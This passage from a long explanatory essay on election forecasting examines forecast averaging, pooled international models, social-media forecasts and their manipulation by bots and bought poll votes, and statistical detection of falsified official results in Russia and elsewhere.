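These results are weak evidence that fundamentals work, because similar formulas gave very different forecasts. Tien and Lewis-Beck used much the same ingredients as Quinn and colleagues, yet their highest House figure was 9 seats below the other team's. Their forecast also changed considerably over time. According to the political scientist Michael Traugott, it went from a loss of 28 Republican seats in October 2025 to 49 in February 2026, as Trump's approval fell. The February figure was the most accurate, but the model is supposed to be reliable in August. When similar formulas produce anything from 17 to 49, one of them will probably be close, but nobody could have said beforehand which one. The poll-based models also raise the question of whether a few good results can ever prove a forecaster's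 skill.

Abramowitz also combines fundamentals with polling. His midterm model, described in Rasmussen Reports' *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House*, uses the generic ballot, a poll question about which party people would support for Congress.

### Averaging the forecasts

If nobody can tell which formula is best, a forecaster can average their forecasts. Suppose the true share is 51%, and one model forecasts 52% and another 48%. Their errors are 1 and 3 points, or 2 on average, but the average forecast is 50%, which is 1 point off. The average forecast's error is never larger than the models' average error, and it is smaller whenever the models fall on both sides of the truth.

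PollyVote, a project that the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong and the political scientists Alfred Cuzán and Randall Jones started in March 2004, averages forecasts in two steps. For its first forecast, it took a separate average within each of four groups: 268 polls, 10 statistical models, 246 daily prices from a betting market and the views of 17 experts. It then averaged the four results, so that the 268 polls would not outweigh the 10 models.

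The final forecasts of the two-party vote missed by 0.3 points in 2004, 0.7 in 2008 and 0.9 in 2012. The team calculated that the combination had beaten each of its components over those three elections. It missed by 1.4 points in 2016, when it forecast 52.5% for Clinton, and by about 0.1 in 2020. This record is far better than that of most single fundamentals models. But polls and markets supply much of the combination's information, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well economic equations predict on their own.

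Averaging forecasts doesn't help when they all err in the same direction. All seven models in 2000 overestimated Gore's vote share, so any average of them did too. A forecast can also be close on the vote share and still pick the wrong president. In 2016 PollyVote forecast 323 electoral votes for Clinton, but she won states worth 232.

### Pooling eighty-six countries

The most direct answer to Linzer is to find more elections. Whiteley added older ones, which brings in voters who lived under very different parties. Ebanks and colleagues used district results, so each congressional election supplies 435 results instead of one. Their pre-campaign forecast uses no district or state polls, only factors such as incumbency, retirements and the usual midterm penalty for the president's party. However, the 435 results are not independent, because a national swing moves most of them together.

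For *Improving election prediction internationally* (2017), Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer assembled more than 500 elections from 86 countries in which voters choose the national leader directly, about 30 times as many elections as Abramowitz had. They added a second data set with detailed polling from 146 rounds of voting. A pooled model can estimate the advantage of incumbency from every country's elections and apply it to a country that has voted only three times and has almost no history to learn from. The United States is the only country in the data where the popular vote doesn't decide the winner, so the team predicted vote shares instead.

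The team took part in two live forecasting experiments, and in out-of-sample tests its models predicted the right winner 80% to 90% of the time. These results are the best evidence that a model trained on pooled data can predict national winners, and much stronger evidence than a good fit to 17 American elections.

Northeastern University's *Study*, a summary from David Lazer's employer, gives 87.9% accuracy for elections in which the incumbent was running, but how impressive that is depends on how often incumbents win. If they win, say, 80% of the time, the model would make about 40% fewer mistakes than somebody who always picked the incumbent. That would be real skill, but much less than 87.9% suggests. Some of those incumbents also won elections that were easier to predict because they were not free.

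A drawback of pooling is that it assumes that what moves voters in one country moves them in another. Kennedy and colleagues found strong effects for political institutions and incumbency, and they found that polls, with some adjustment, predict well even in developing countries. They found only relatively weak direct evidence for economic indicators, which is awkward for the American models. Economic voting may be weaker elsewhere, or poorer countries may measure their economies badly. It is also possible that the American equations, fitted to so few elections, overstate the effect of GDP.

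The international data do support another part of Abramowitz's formula. Sitting leaders were more likely to win, but the advantage did not pass to a new candidate from the same party. His T term likewise adds 4.3 points for a first-term president and nothing for a would-be successor such as Clinton in 2016.

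## 2009 to 2024: forecasting from social media, and the bots and bought votes in it

The academics who wrote election equations had too few elections to learn from, while researchers who used social media had an enormous amount of data about a single election. Most of the social media researchers used Twitter, a website launched in 2006 where people posted public messages of up to 140 characters, because they could collect its messages for free. Around 2010, researchers were using these messages, called tweets, to estimate cinema takings, flu outbreaks and stock market movements, and they soon turned to elections.

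### Counting tweets in Germany

*Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) claimed that tweets could forecast an election, and many later researchers tried to repeat its result. The study collected 104,003 tweets that named a party in the German parliament or one of its leading politicians. They were posted from August 13 to September 19, 2009, shortly before the federal election of September 27. The study counted the tweets naming each of six parties and treated a party's share of the total as its forecast share of the vote. This method ignored what the tweets said, so a tweet insulting the Social Democrats raised their forecast as much as one praising them.

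The parties ranked in the same order by tweets as by votes. The rule missed their vote shares by an average of 1.65 points, slightly worse than the final polls. Repeating the previous election's result would have missed by 3.75 points.

This was surprising, because the people who wrote the tweets were not a cross-section of German voters. Germany had 1.8 million Twitter users in June 2009, and 71% of them had visited the site only once. In the sample, 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues accepted that the sample might not be representative, but suggested that the large number of participants might make up for it, as the *Literary Digest* had hoped in 1936.

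### The Pirate Party

In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) collected a separate, larger set of tweets from the same campaign, with 178,825 mentions of the six parties. They applied the same rule over the same dates and got an average error of 1.51 points, reproducing the original finding.

They then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, to the count. It had a large online following and was standing in the election, but it had never won seats in the federal parliament. It received 34.8% of the mentions, nearly twice as many as any rival, so the rule predicted it would lead the next government. It won 2.1% of the vote, and the average error rose to more than 9 points.

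In the table, the six-party columns use the tweets Tumasjan and colleagues collected, and the seven-party columns use those Jungherr and colleagues collected. The vote columns show each party's share of the listed parties' combined vote.

| Party | Tweets, six parties | Votes, six parties | Tweets, seven parties | Votes, seven parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU) | 30.1% | 29.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
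| Social Democrats (SPD) | 26.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| Liberals (FDP) | 17.3% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| The Left | 12.4% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Greens | 8.0% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Christian Social Union (CSU) | 5.6% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Pirate Party | – | – | 34.8% | 2.1% |

One defence is that nobody expected the Pirates to enter parliament, so it was reasonable to leave them out. Jungherr and colleagues replied that this expectation presumably came from opinion polls. If the method needs polls to decide which parties to count, it can't be an independent alternative to them.

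The error also depended on the dates chosen. Tumasjan and colleagues did not explain why their period ran from August 13, an ordinary Thursday, to September 19, a Saturday eight days before the vote. Jungherr and colleagues tried six other periods, and all six gave larger errors. Extending the original period to election day raised the error from 1.51 to 2.13 points, and using only its last three days raised it to 3.34.

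A forecaster who makes choices like these after the election can overfit without writing an equation. The seven periods, each with or without the Pirates, give 14 rules. Choosing whether to count tweets or users, and whether to include politicians' names, raises the number to 56, with only one election result to judge them by. A forecaster who tries them all and publishes the best will report a small error even if the match is luck, much as Gary Smith could match ten elections with temperatures by searching through enough cities.

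Nobody has shown that Tumasjan and colleagues searched in this way. But they published the rule after they knew the result, so only an out-of-sample test could show whether it worked. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) stood by their conclusions in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*.

### The same method in other elections

Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello tested Twitter forecasts on six US congressional races from 2010 in two papers, *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter* and *How Not To Predict Elections*. They collected about a week of tweets that named the candidates and applied two forecasting rules. One counted tweets, and the other used a simple form of sentiment analysis, in which a program compared each tweet with a list of positive and negative words to try to separate praise from criticism.

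Each rule picked the winner in three of the six races, no better than tossing a coin, while always picking the incumbent is right about nine times in ten. Counting tweets gave the right winner in Kentucky but missed the vote shares by 39.6 points. In Massachusetts it missed by only 6.3 points but gave the wrong winner. Overall, the researchers found no correlation between the Twitter figures and the results.

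Word lists are a crude way to read political messages, which are often sarcastic. Gayo-Avello had tested this method on the 2008 presidential election, when a website called TwitVote asked people to tweet how they had voted. He compared some users' reported votes with the votes a program inferred from their other tweets. The program was correct for 88.8% of the users it labelled Barack Obama voters, but only 17.7% of those it labelled John McCain voters. Random guessing would have been correct for about 86% and 14%, because about 86% of the TwitVote users had voted for Obama.

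Errors in classifying individual tweets cancel out in a large sample only if the program makes as many in one direction as in the other. Supporters of the method had argued that the errors would cancel out, but here most of the people the program labelled as McCain voters had voted for Obama.

Gayo-Avello also tried to correct for age. He matched users' names and counties with public records, found the ages of about 2,500 of them, and weighted their tweets to reflect how many people of each age had voted in 2004. This reduced the average error from 13.1 to 11.6 points, but using the previous election's result as the prediction would have given an error of 5.9 points.

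Gayo-Avello (2013) judged all the published studies against that baseline in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Election | Repeat the last result | Count tweets | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, selected states | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
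| US 2010, six races | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch Senate 2011 | 2.38 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| France 2012, presidential run-off | 4.70 | – | 3.26 |
| France 2012, parliament, first round | 4.68 | – | 2.38 |

Counting tweets beat the baseline in three elections out of six, and sentiment analysis beat it in five. However, the Irish and Dutch researchers also used opinion polls to train or adjust their programs, so some of the accuracy came from the polls. The French results are the most encouraging, because the team used a more advanced program that learned from labelled examples, but they were still less accurate than French polls. As in Gayo-Avello's earlier review, all of these researchers did their calculations after the vote. He adds that researchers tend to publish their successes and not their failures, so the table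 probably overstates the method's accuracy.

Adding tweets to other information did not help much either. Gayo-Avello also reviewed a study of about 700 candidates in the 2010 US elections. Its model picked 81.5% of the winners without tweets and 83.8% with them.

MacWilliams (2015), in *Forecasting models using Facebook data can be more accurate*, combined Facebook data with fundamentals to forecast 16 close US Senate races in 2014. He reported that his model was more accurate than five of six leading forecasts, but the comparison does not show how much of that accuracy came from the Facebook data and how much from the fundamentals.

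Internet searches, like tweets, were unreliable predictors of elections. Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj tested whether Google search volume could predict US congressional races. It predicted one group of races well in 2008 but did badly on the same kind of race in 2010. Predicting that the incumbent would win was more accurate than using search volume.

In 2013 Fabio Rojas, a sociologist at Indiana University, wrote in *The Washington Post* that his team's Twitter data had predicted the winner in 404 of 406 "competitive" House races in 2010. The great majority of House seats are safe for one party, so most of the 406 cannot have been competitive in the usual sense. Nagler disputed the claim in *No, you can't predict US congressional election outcomes with tweet shares* (2013).

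Huberty (2015), in *Can we vote with our tweet?*, examined social media methods as forecasts of elections that had not yet happened, and concluded that every known method had failed. He blamed the data rather than the programs, because social media users are not a stable or representative sample of voters and researchers know too little about them to correct for it. He expected that social media would probably never replace polls. Today's language programs can handle sarcasm far better than word lists did, but even a perfect reading of every tweet would leave out the voters who never tweet.

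### Argentina 2019

The best later case for the method comes from Argentina, where the polls failed badly. Argentina holds compulsory primaries for all parties on the same day. In August 2019 the two main parties had only one presidential candidate each, so the primary was in effect a rehearsal for the October election. Polls showed President Mauricio Macri roughly level with his challenger, Alberto Fernández, and some pollsters told foreign investors that Macri would win by a point. Fernández won by 16 points. Argentina's main share index fell by about 40%, and one hedge fund lost about $1 billion in a month, largely on Argentine investments.

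Zhou and Makse (2019), in *Artificial intelligence for elections*, said that Twitter had shown a lead of this size. They had collected 45 million tweets from 2 million users since March. They removed tweets from accounts that looked automated, then sorted the most popular hashtags (searchable labels in tweets) by the candidate they favoured. They used tweets containing these hashtags to train a program that classified the rest, and assigned each user to the candidate whom most of that user's tweets supported. This method improves on the German one because it distinguishes support from criticism and counts a person who tweets a hundred times only once.

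Zhou and Makse estimated Fernández's lead in two ways. Using only the last 14 days of tweets, they had him 7 points ahead just before the primary. Using all tweets since March and adjusting for the make-up of the population, they had him 16 points ahead, which matched the result. They judged the cumulative figure the better predictor, but their paper is dated October 24, more than ten weeks after the primary, so they could already see which estimate was closer.

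The paper also contained a real forecast, three days before the general election of October 27:

| | Forecast, October 24 | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández | 47.5% | 48.2% |
| Macri | 30.9% | 40.3% |
| Other candidates | 21.6% | 11.5% |

The forecast had the right winner and almost exactly the right share for Fernández, but it put Macri more than 9 points too low. Fernández won by 8 points, half the forecast lead. Anyone who assumed that October's result would match August's would also have predicted a 16-point lead, without using any tweets.

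The cumulative figure probably caused part of the miss, because it gives a tweet from March as much weight as one from October. Somebody who posted 50 tweets for a minor candidate before August and 20 for Macri in October would still count as a supporter of the minor candidate. Zhou and Makse acknowledged that the measure was "quite static" and checked that it gave similar answers from different starting dates, but this check could not show whether voters had changed their minds since the primary. The errors fit this explanation, since the minor candidates did about 10 points worse than forecast and Macri did about 9 points better.

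Users with no clear preference may explain the rest. *Why polls fail to predict elections* (Zhou, Serafino and colleagues, 2021) presented several versions of the model after the election. One version put everyone it could not classify into the "other" group. It gave other candidates 21.6%, the same as the October forecast, and missed the result by an average of 6.7 points. A version that guessed some of these people's loyalties from the accounts they retweeted missed by 4.2 points, and one that did this for all of them missed by about half a point.

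The team called the last version the best predictor, but they chose it by comparing all the versions with the official result. The work in Germany ten years earlier had the same problem, although its software was less advanced. In the team's data, each candidate's share depended heavily on the method of counting. On an average day, 54% of the tweets that their program could classify favoured Macri. When they counted users each day instead of tweets, the two candidates were almost level. Fernández had a big lead only when they added up each user's tweets over several months.

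The paper does provide evidence about why the polls failed. The polling firm Elypsis, which had put Macri a point ahead, questioned the same 1,900 people before and after the primary. About 18% of them, and 33% of those aged 16 to 30, reported voting differently than they had said they would. Zhou and colleagues mostly attribute this to people hiding their support for a controversial ticket, though they concede that some may have decided late. The Elypsis sample also had too few young people, whom Twitter reaches more easily. That may be why the Twitter forecast did better in August, but reaching more young people would not help in a country where few of them vote.

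By 2026 the approach had lost most of its appeal to forecasters. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, so researchers could no longer collect as much data as before. None of the forecasts of the 2026 US midterms described above relied on social media posts.

### Fake accounts

The errors described so far came mostly from real people who did not resemble the electorate. But anybody can also open several accounts or write a bot, a program that posts automatically. Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello warned in 2011 that if politicians and advertisers cared about their image on social media, somebody would try to tamper with it. Gayo-Avello found two years later that none of the published forecasts had removed spam, propaganda or automated accounts.

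A simple count of party mentions is easy to manipulate. In Tumasjan and colleagues' data, the Greens had 8,250 of 102,666 party mentions, or 8%. To raise them to 12%, a supporter would have needed about 4,600 extra tweets over the 38 days, or about 122 a day, which six people could have posted at about 20 tweets each. Zhou and Makse's method is harder to manipulate because it counts each account once, so the supporter would need thousands of accounts.

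The Argentine team removed bots by keeping only tweets sent from Twitter's own apps and website, which they could do because Twitter recorded the program that sent each tweet. This excluded about 18,000 accounts, which had posted some 538,000 tweets, under 1% of the total. These bots favoured Fernández more than ordinary users did, but there were too few to matter much.

This test cannot catch people who run fake accounts by hand. In South Korea's 2012 presidential election, intelligence agents secretly supported one candidate through Twitter accounts that they ran themselves and tried to make look genuine. When fake accounts disrupted discussion under the hashtag of a protest movement in Mexico, researchers found that only 10% to 14% of the accounts looked like bots. People seem to have run the others.

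More sophisticated detectors look at many features of an account, such as its posting times and contacts, but they make mistakes too. Suppose 50 accounts in 1,000 are bots, and a detector correctly classifies 91% of bots and 91% of real people. It will flag about 46 of the bots and about 86 of the 950 real people. If a forecaster deleted every flagged account, nearly two-thirds of the deleted accounts would belong to real people.

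### Bought votes in Twitter polls

In 2015 Twitter began letting users post polls. In *Election Polls on Social Media*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) studied how people used these polls during the 2020 US presidential election. Their random 10% sample of all tweets contained 12,990 polls with both Donald Trump and Joe Biden among the answers. That implies about 130,000 such polls on the whole platform, with more than 20 million votes in total, over eight times as many as the *Literary Digest* poll received in 1936.

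To measure the bias, the researchers examined 1,440 Twitter polls that asked people whom they supported or who would win. Trump averaged 58% in these polls but won 46.8% of the actual vote. Professional polls averaged 42% for him, a smaller error in the opposite direction. The Twitter polls also varied far more, typically differing from their average by 27 points, compared with about 3 for the professional polls.

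In June 2020 the Polish state broadcaster TVP INFO said that about half of the 35,202 votes in its own Twitter poll on a presidential debate were fraudulent. The broadcaster had noticed that the public vote count was much higher than the count Twitter showed privately to the account that posted the poll.

Scarano and colleagues tested this by buying votes. They found shops through a Google search for "buy Twitter poll votes", posted their own polls, ordered 100 votes for each and added one genuine vote from another account. In all nine trials they list, the public count rose to between 120 and 138 because the shops delivered more votes than ordered, while the private count was always 1. Twitter apparently recognised all the bought votes as suspicious but still included them in the public count.

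The researchers could therefore use the gap between the two counts to look for bought votes in real polls. They asked 984 people who had posted election polls in 2020 for their private counts, but only 22 replied. Those 22 polls had 3,605 public votes and 1,555 private ones, so 57% of the public votes were "questionable".

The private count can leave out genuine votes too, so the 57% of votes missing from it were not necessarily all fake. As a check, the team posted another poll and emailed colleagues at one of their universities asking them to vote. No one bought any votes, yet 33 of the 82 votes, or 40%, were missing from the private count. If Twitter always leaves out 40% of genuine votes, then 1,555 private votes imply about 2,600 genuine ones, and about 1,000 of the 3,605 votes, or 28%, might be fake. This is a rough figure, since it depends on a single check with 82 votes and on the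 2% of people who were willing to answer.

The timing is somewhat better evidence of manipulation. Every poll in the group from before election day had more questionable votes than the 40% rate would explain, but only some of the later polls did. Bots were also more common among the accounts that shared or liked election polls in the two weeks before the vote than in the two weeks after it. But foreign accounts were less common around election polls than around ordinary Twitter polls, which is not what one would expect if foreign governments had organised the voting.

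Fake votes were probably not the main reason that the polls favoured Trump. The people who posted the polls were 76% male and leaned to the right, and those who shared and liked them leaned further right. The researchers' formula relating Trump's share in 595 polls to the characteristics of the accounts involved explained about half of the variation. Trump's share was much higher in polls that Republicans liked. It was also about 22 points higher if the poll's author was probably a bot, other things being equal. These are correlations, and a poll that already showed Trump winning may have attracted Republicans.

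UMass Amherst went further than the paper in its own summary, announcing that questionable votes had "significantly skewed" the polls and that many of them might have come from troll farms, businesses that sell fake activity. But the study did not establish which candidate the questionable votes went to. The 22 polls with known private counts averaged 60% for Trump, about the same as the other polls.

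Some people used polls like these to argue that elections were rigged. Two researchers read a random sample of 1,000 election polls and agreed that 19 cast doubt on professional polls, the media's coverage or the election itself. At that rate, people posted about 2,500 such polls in 2020. A keyword search found 85 examples, most from after election day, and the 47 still online had 10,075 votes in total. Many of the people who posted them said they wanted an "unbiased" or "accurate" poll to set against the professional ones. The study did not measure whether seeing or voting in these polls made anyone more likely to believe in fraud.

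In 2024, according to UMass Amherst, Trump averaged 72% against Biden in polls on X, and he posted a screenshot of one that had him at 70.1%. He won that year, against Kamala Harris, with just under half the vote. The polls on X were right about the winner but overstated his support by more than 20 points.

### Romania 2024

Romania's 2024 presidential election is a more extreme case of an inflated signal that pointed to the first-round winner. Most opinion polls had Călin Georgescu, a nationalist running as an independent, below 10%, but he came first on November 24 with about 23%. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok, where his clips spread very quickly in the last weeks before the vote.

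On December 4, Romania's president released intelligence documents describing a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in promoting Georgescu two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the run-off. The annulment was not over false counting, as the court had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier, after a recount.

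Someone forecasting the first round from TikTok in mid-November would have noticed Georgescu when most pollsters had not. Removing every suspicious account might then have made the forecast worse, because propaganda that reaches real people can win real votes. The fake accounts may have helped cause the result as well as distorting the data. Votes bought for a Twitter poll, by contrast, change the poll's count without necessarily changing anyone's opinion.

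A forecaster would still find this hard to use, because a candidate or party that gets a lot of attention might win 23% of the vote, as Georgescu did, or 2%, as the Pirates did. Fake accounts make it harder, because the forecaster has to estimate how many of the views came from real people and how many of those people the videos persuaded. In November 2024 nobody outside TikTok and the intelligence services was in a good position to estimate either.

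## 2011 to 2026: models trained on falsified official results

Romania's top court annulled an election whose votes officials had counted correctly, but in some countries officials falsify the count itself. That is a harder problem for forecasters than fake accounts or bought votes, because models are trained on official results and everyone judges forecasts against those same results.

### A model that learns the fraud

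In a constructed example, two parties compete in a country where honest polls before every election put the ruling party at 44%, which is its true level of support. Officials announce 54% each time. A model fitted to four such elections therefore adds 10 points to the party's polling figure. It forecasts 54% for the fifth election, and officials again announce 54%.

The model has now predicted an out-of-sample official result with no error. A forecaster who relied on the polls has missed the party's official share by 10 points, and the margin by 20, in all five elections, so choosing between the two by their records would mean choosing the wrong one.

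Before the sixth election, protests force the government to accept an honest count. The polls again put the ruling party at 44%, the model forecasts 54%, and the party gets 44% and loses. Because the model's earlier forecasts had all been correct, it would probably have rated the party a near-certain winner. A 99% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.98.

The forecaster could not have detected the falsification from the polls and the announced results alone. If the ruling party's supporters had been reluctant to talk to pollsters, the polls would also have shown 44% and an honest count 54%, and adding 10 points would have been right. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the count itself.

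False results can also distort polls, because many pollsters weight their samples by past vote, the same correction that Lohr and Brick applied to the *Literary Digest*'s cards. In the example, 44% of an honest sample remember voting for the ruling party, but the official figure is 54%. The pollster therefore gives each of them a weight of 54/44, or 1.23, and everybody else a weight of 46/56, or 0.82. If nobody has changed their mind, the weighted poll shows the ruling party at 54%, which removes the gap between polls and results that was the only sign of a problem.

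### How officials change a result

Officials can stuff ballot boxes, switch votes between parties, or ignore the ballots and invent the totals. The table shows a hypothetical polling station with 1,000 registered voters, where 400 people vote and 140 of them choose the ruling party.

| What officials did | Turnout | Ruling party's votes | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted honestly | 40% | 140 of 400 | 35% |
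| Stuffed 200 ballots | 60% | 340 of 600 | 56.7% |
| Switched 80 votes | 40% | 220 of 400 | 55% |
| Invented the totals | 70% | 560 of 700 | 80% |

Ballot stuffing raises both turnout and the ruling party's share of the vote. On a plot of polling stations with turnout on the horizontal axis and the party's share on the vertical axis, honest stations form a cloud and stuffed ones trail off towards the top right, in a shape Russian analysts call a comet's tail. Switching votes doesn't change turnout, so it leaves no such tail. Invented totals often give round percentages, because an official who wants to report 70% turnout calculates the number of ballots from that figure.

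Analysts have also looked for odd patterns in the digits of vote counts using Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in many kinds of data. These tests have a poor reputation because nobody has established what digits a fair election should produce.

### Russia, 2000 to 2012

Russia is the most studied case, partly because its election commission publishes results for each of about 95,000 polling stations. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) examined seven national elections from 2000 to 2012. The paper counted the stations where turnout or the winner's share came within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. That window covers a tenth of all possible values, so an honest station has about a 10% chance of landing in it on each measure, and about a 19% chance on at least one.

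Small stations complicate this, since every possible turnout at a station with 100 voters is a whole percentage. The team therefore simulated each election 10,000 times, letting every voter at every station decide at random with the probabilities that the official figures implied. In 2000 and 2003 the real number of stations with round percentages was within the normal range of the simulations. From 2004 on it was higher than in any simulation, exceeding the average by about 1,000 stations in most elections and by almost 2,000 in 2008.

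Chance alone would produce a total of about 17,000 and would rarely move it by more than about 300, so it cannot easily explain an excess of 1,000. Tired officials rounding their counts cannot easily explain it either. The stations' paper records contain only numbers of ballots, and a round percentage usually needs an unround number. At a station with 974 voters, for example, an official who wants 70% turnout has to report 682. When the researchers removed stations with counts ending in zero, the excess barely shrank. They also found no excess at half percentages, such as 70.5%.

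The test gives good evidence that somebody tampered with results, but it does not measure how much, because it misses falsified figures that are not round percentages, such as 71.3%.

Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, tried to measure the extent of the fraud. Their model starts with a fair election, drawing each district's turnout and vote share from bell curves fitted to the country's results. It then moves ballots from non-voters and the opposition to the winner, taking some of them in one fraction of districts, which the team calls incremental fraud, and nearly all of them in another, which it calls extreme fraud. The team tried every pair of fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, kept the pair whose simulated results looked most like the real ones, and averaged over 100 repetitions.

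| Election | Districts with incremental fraud | Districts with extreme fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Russia 2011, parliament | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia 2012, president | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda, president | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland, parliament | 0% | 0% |

The estimates for the other eight countries, which included Canada, Poland and Spain, were zero or close to it. The 64% is a share of districts, not votes, and some of those districts may have gained only a few ballots. Fraud is the only thing in the model that can stretch the cloud of results towards the top right, so the model attributes any such stretching to fraud, whatever the cause. Extreme fraud is harder to explain by other causes. In 2011 about 3,000 districts, with more than two million voters in total, reported turnout near 100% and every vote for the ruling party, United Russia.

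The best evidence on Russia comes from an experiment that Kobak and colleagues cite. In 2011 Ruben Enikolopov and other economists helped to place independent observers at 156 randomly chosen polling stations in Moscow. United Russia averaged about 36% at those stations and about 47% at the others. Because of the random selection, differences between neighbourhoods cannot explain the gap. *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (2012) also reports that results differed substantially between stations with paper ballots and those with electronic counting.

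A small amount of fraud can change the winner of a close vote. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) estimated that ballot stuffing occurred at about 6% of polling stations. The estimated combined effect of ballot stuffing and apparent voter intimidation was just large enough to turn a "No" into the official "Yes". If so, a model trained to predict winners from official results would learn from a wrong label.

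### The 2026 Duma election

Russia held elections for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, from September 18 to 20, 2026. Meduza's *United Russia secures constitutional majority in State Duma with 355 seats* (2026) gives the official turnout as 59.32%. Officials credited United Russia with 58% of the party-list vote and 355 of the 450 seats.

Two independent outlets, IStories and Novaya Gazeta Europe, estimated United Russia's real share at 35% and 34%. Both used a method that Sergey Shpilkin, the physicist who worked with Kobak, has applied to Russian elections since 2007. It assumes that officials counted the other parties' votes correctly and that United Russia's true share does not depend on turnout. The analyst finds the cluster of apparently honest stations, calculates the ratio of United Russia votes to other votes there, and applies that ratio to the other parties' votes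 at every station.

United Russia officially had about 30 million paper votes. If that was 58% of all paper votes, the other parties had about 21.7 million. At the honest stations, the ratio of United Russia's votes to the other parties' was 35 to 65, which would give United Russia about 11.7 million votes and leave 18.3 million unexplained. Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, an article for IStories, calculated 18.4 million unexplained votes from the results published by the evening of September 21, when the commission had entered 94% of the count and several regions were still incomplete. He took the honest ratio from stations with turnout between 20% and 29%, and left out Moscow, where about 80% of votes were electronic.

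The two outlets' agreement is weak confirmation because they applied the same method to the same official data. Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) explains that the method works only if ballot stuffing far exceeds other kinds of fraud and many stations still count honestly. Leonid Volkov, an opposition politician, criticised the method's use in 2026 on these grounds. In the 2024 presidential election, the cloud of honest stations vanished. Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) found that the cloud remained in the Duma vote but was much smaller and thinner than in 2021.

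Vote switching also distorts the method's estimate. At the constructed station where officials switched 80 votes, the other parties are left with 180. The honest ratio then implies 97 genuine votes for the ruling party, so the method counts 123 of its 220 votes as false instead of 80. Switching seems to have happened in Moscow. Shukshin (2026), in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, found 73 changes to results that the commission had published there, all of which moved votes from one party to another. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) cites polling station 2700, where United Russia had 21.5% in the original record.

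Some of the switched votes went to A Just Russia, a small party that was in danger of losing its seats. This contradicts the assumption that officials counted the other parties' votes honestly. The Insider's *Novaya Gazeta Europe analysis shows Putin’s party would have won only 34%* (2026) notes that the analysis excluded several regions where the outlet suspected large-scale switching. Shukshin says that estimates of the false votes range from 9 million to 18 million, depending on the method and how much data the analyst had.

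Despite these problems, the estimates for the last three Duma elections form a pattern that matters to forecasters. The 2016 figures are from Euromaidan Press' *Statistical method reveals voting fraud of Russia’s pro-Putin party* (2016), and the 2021 figures are from RFE/RL.

| Duma election | United Russia, official | Estimate without stuffing | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54.2% | 40% | 14 |
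| 2021 | nearly 50% | 31–33% | 17 to 19 |
| 2026 | 58% | 34–35% | 23 to 24 |

A model trained on falsified results can fail to predict later official results, even though those are falsified too, because the amount of falsification can change. If the estimates are roughly right, United Russia's real support fell after 2016 and then recovered a little, while falsification grew with each election. A model that had learned to add the 2021 gap between estimated and official support would have forecast about 53% for 2026, 5 points below the announced result.

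The Russian polls look much like the constructed example. A week before the 2026 vote, according to Kommersant's *Единороссам прочат лучшую половину* (2026), the state-owned pollster VTsIOM and another large firm, the Public Opinion Foundation, forecast about 50% for United Russia. VTsIOM's exit poll put the party at 49.4%, according to RIA Novosti's *Exit poll* (2026). These figures are 8 points below the official result but, if Shpilkin's method is right, about 15 points above the party's real share. The overstatement could come from frightened respondents, pollsters who allowed for some fraud, or falsified polls.

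### Innocent explanations

Turnout and the winner's share can rise together in an honest election. Suppose city stations have 35% turnout and give the ruling party 30%, while village stations have 70% turnout and give it 60%. The party's share rises with turnout even though nobody has added a ballot, and Shpilkin's method would treat the villages' extra support as fraud. Russia's low-turnout stations are probably more urban than average, so his 35% estimate of the ruling party's share may be too low for the country as a whole. If officials also switched votes at the supposedly honest stations, the estimate is too high.

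Unusual patterns in election results can have causes other than fraud. In Klimek and colleagues' data, Canada's results form two separate clouds because French-speaking Quebec votes differently from the rest of the country. Finland's single cloud spreads in two directions, apparently because controversy over the nationalist True Finns party brought out extra voters on both sides. In Georgia, critics of the government pointed to odd patterns in the 2024 parliamentary election. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Dream statistics* (2024) concluded that regional differences might have produced them, and that such differences are almost impossible to tell apart from falsification. It still concluded that there was probably some fraud, though not ballot stuffing.

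Large-scale fraud can also have little effect on the winner's share. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 22 million fake votes cast for Putin in presidential election* (2024) estimated that at least 22 million of the 64.7 million offline votes for Vladimir Putin in March 2024 were false. Removing them lowers Putin's share only from 87% to 81%. Training on this election would distort a model of vote shares less than training on the 2026 Duma vote, but it would make a model of turnout badly wrong.

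### Venezuela 2024

Every voting machine in Venezuela prints a tally sheet when polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. After the presidential election of July 28, 2024, the opposition collected these copies, scanned them and put them online, so analysts did not have to infer the fraud from statistics.

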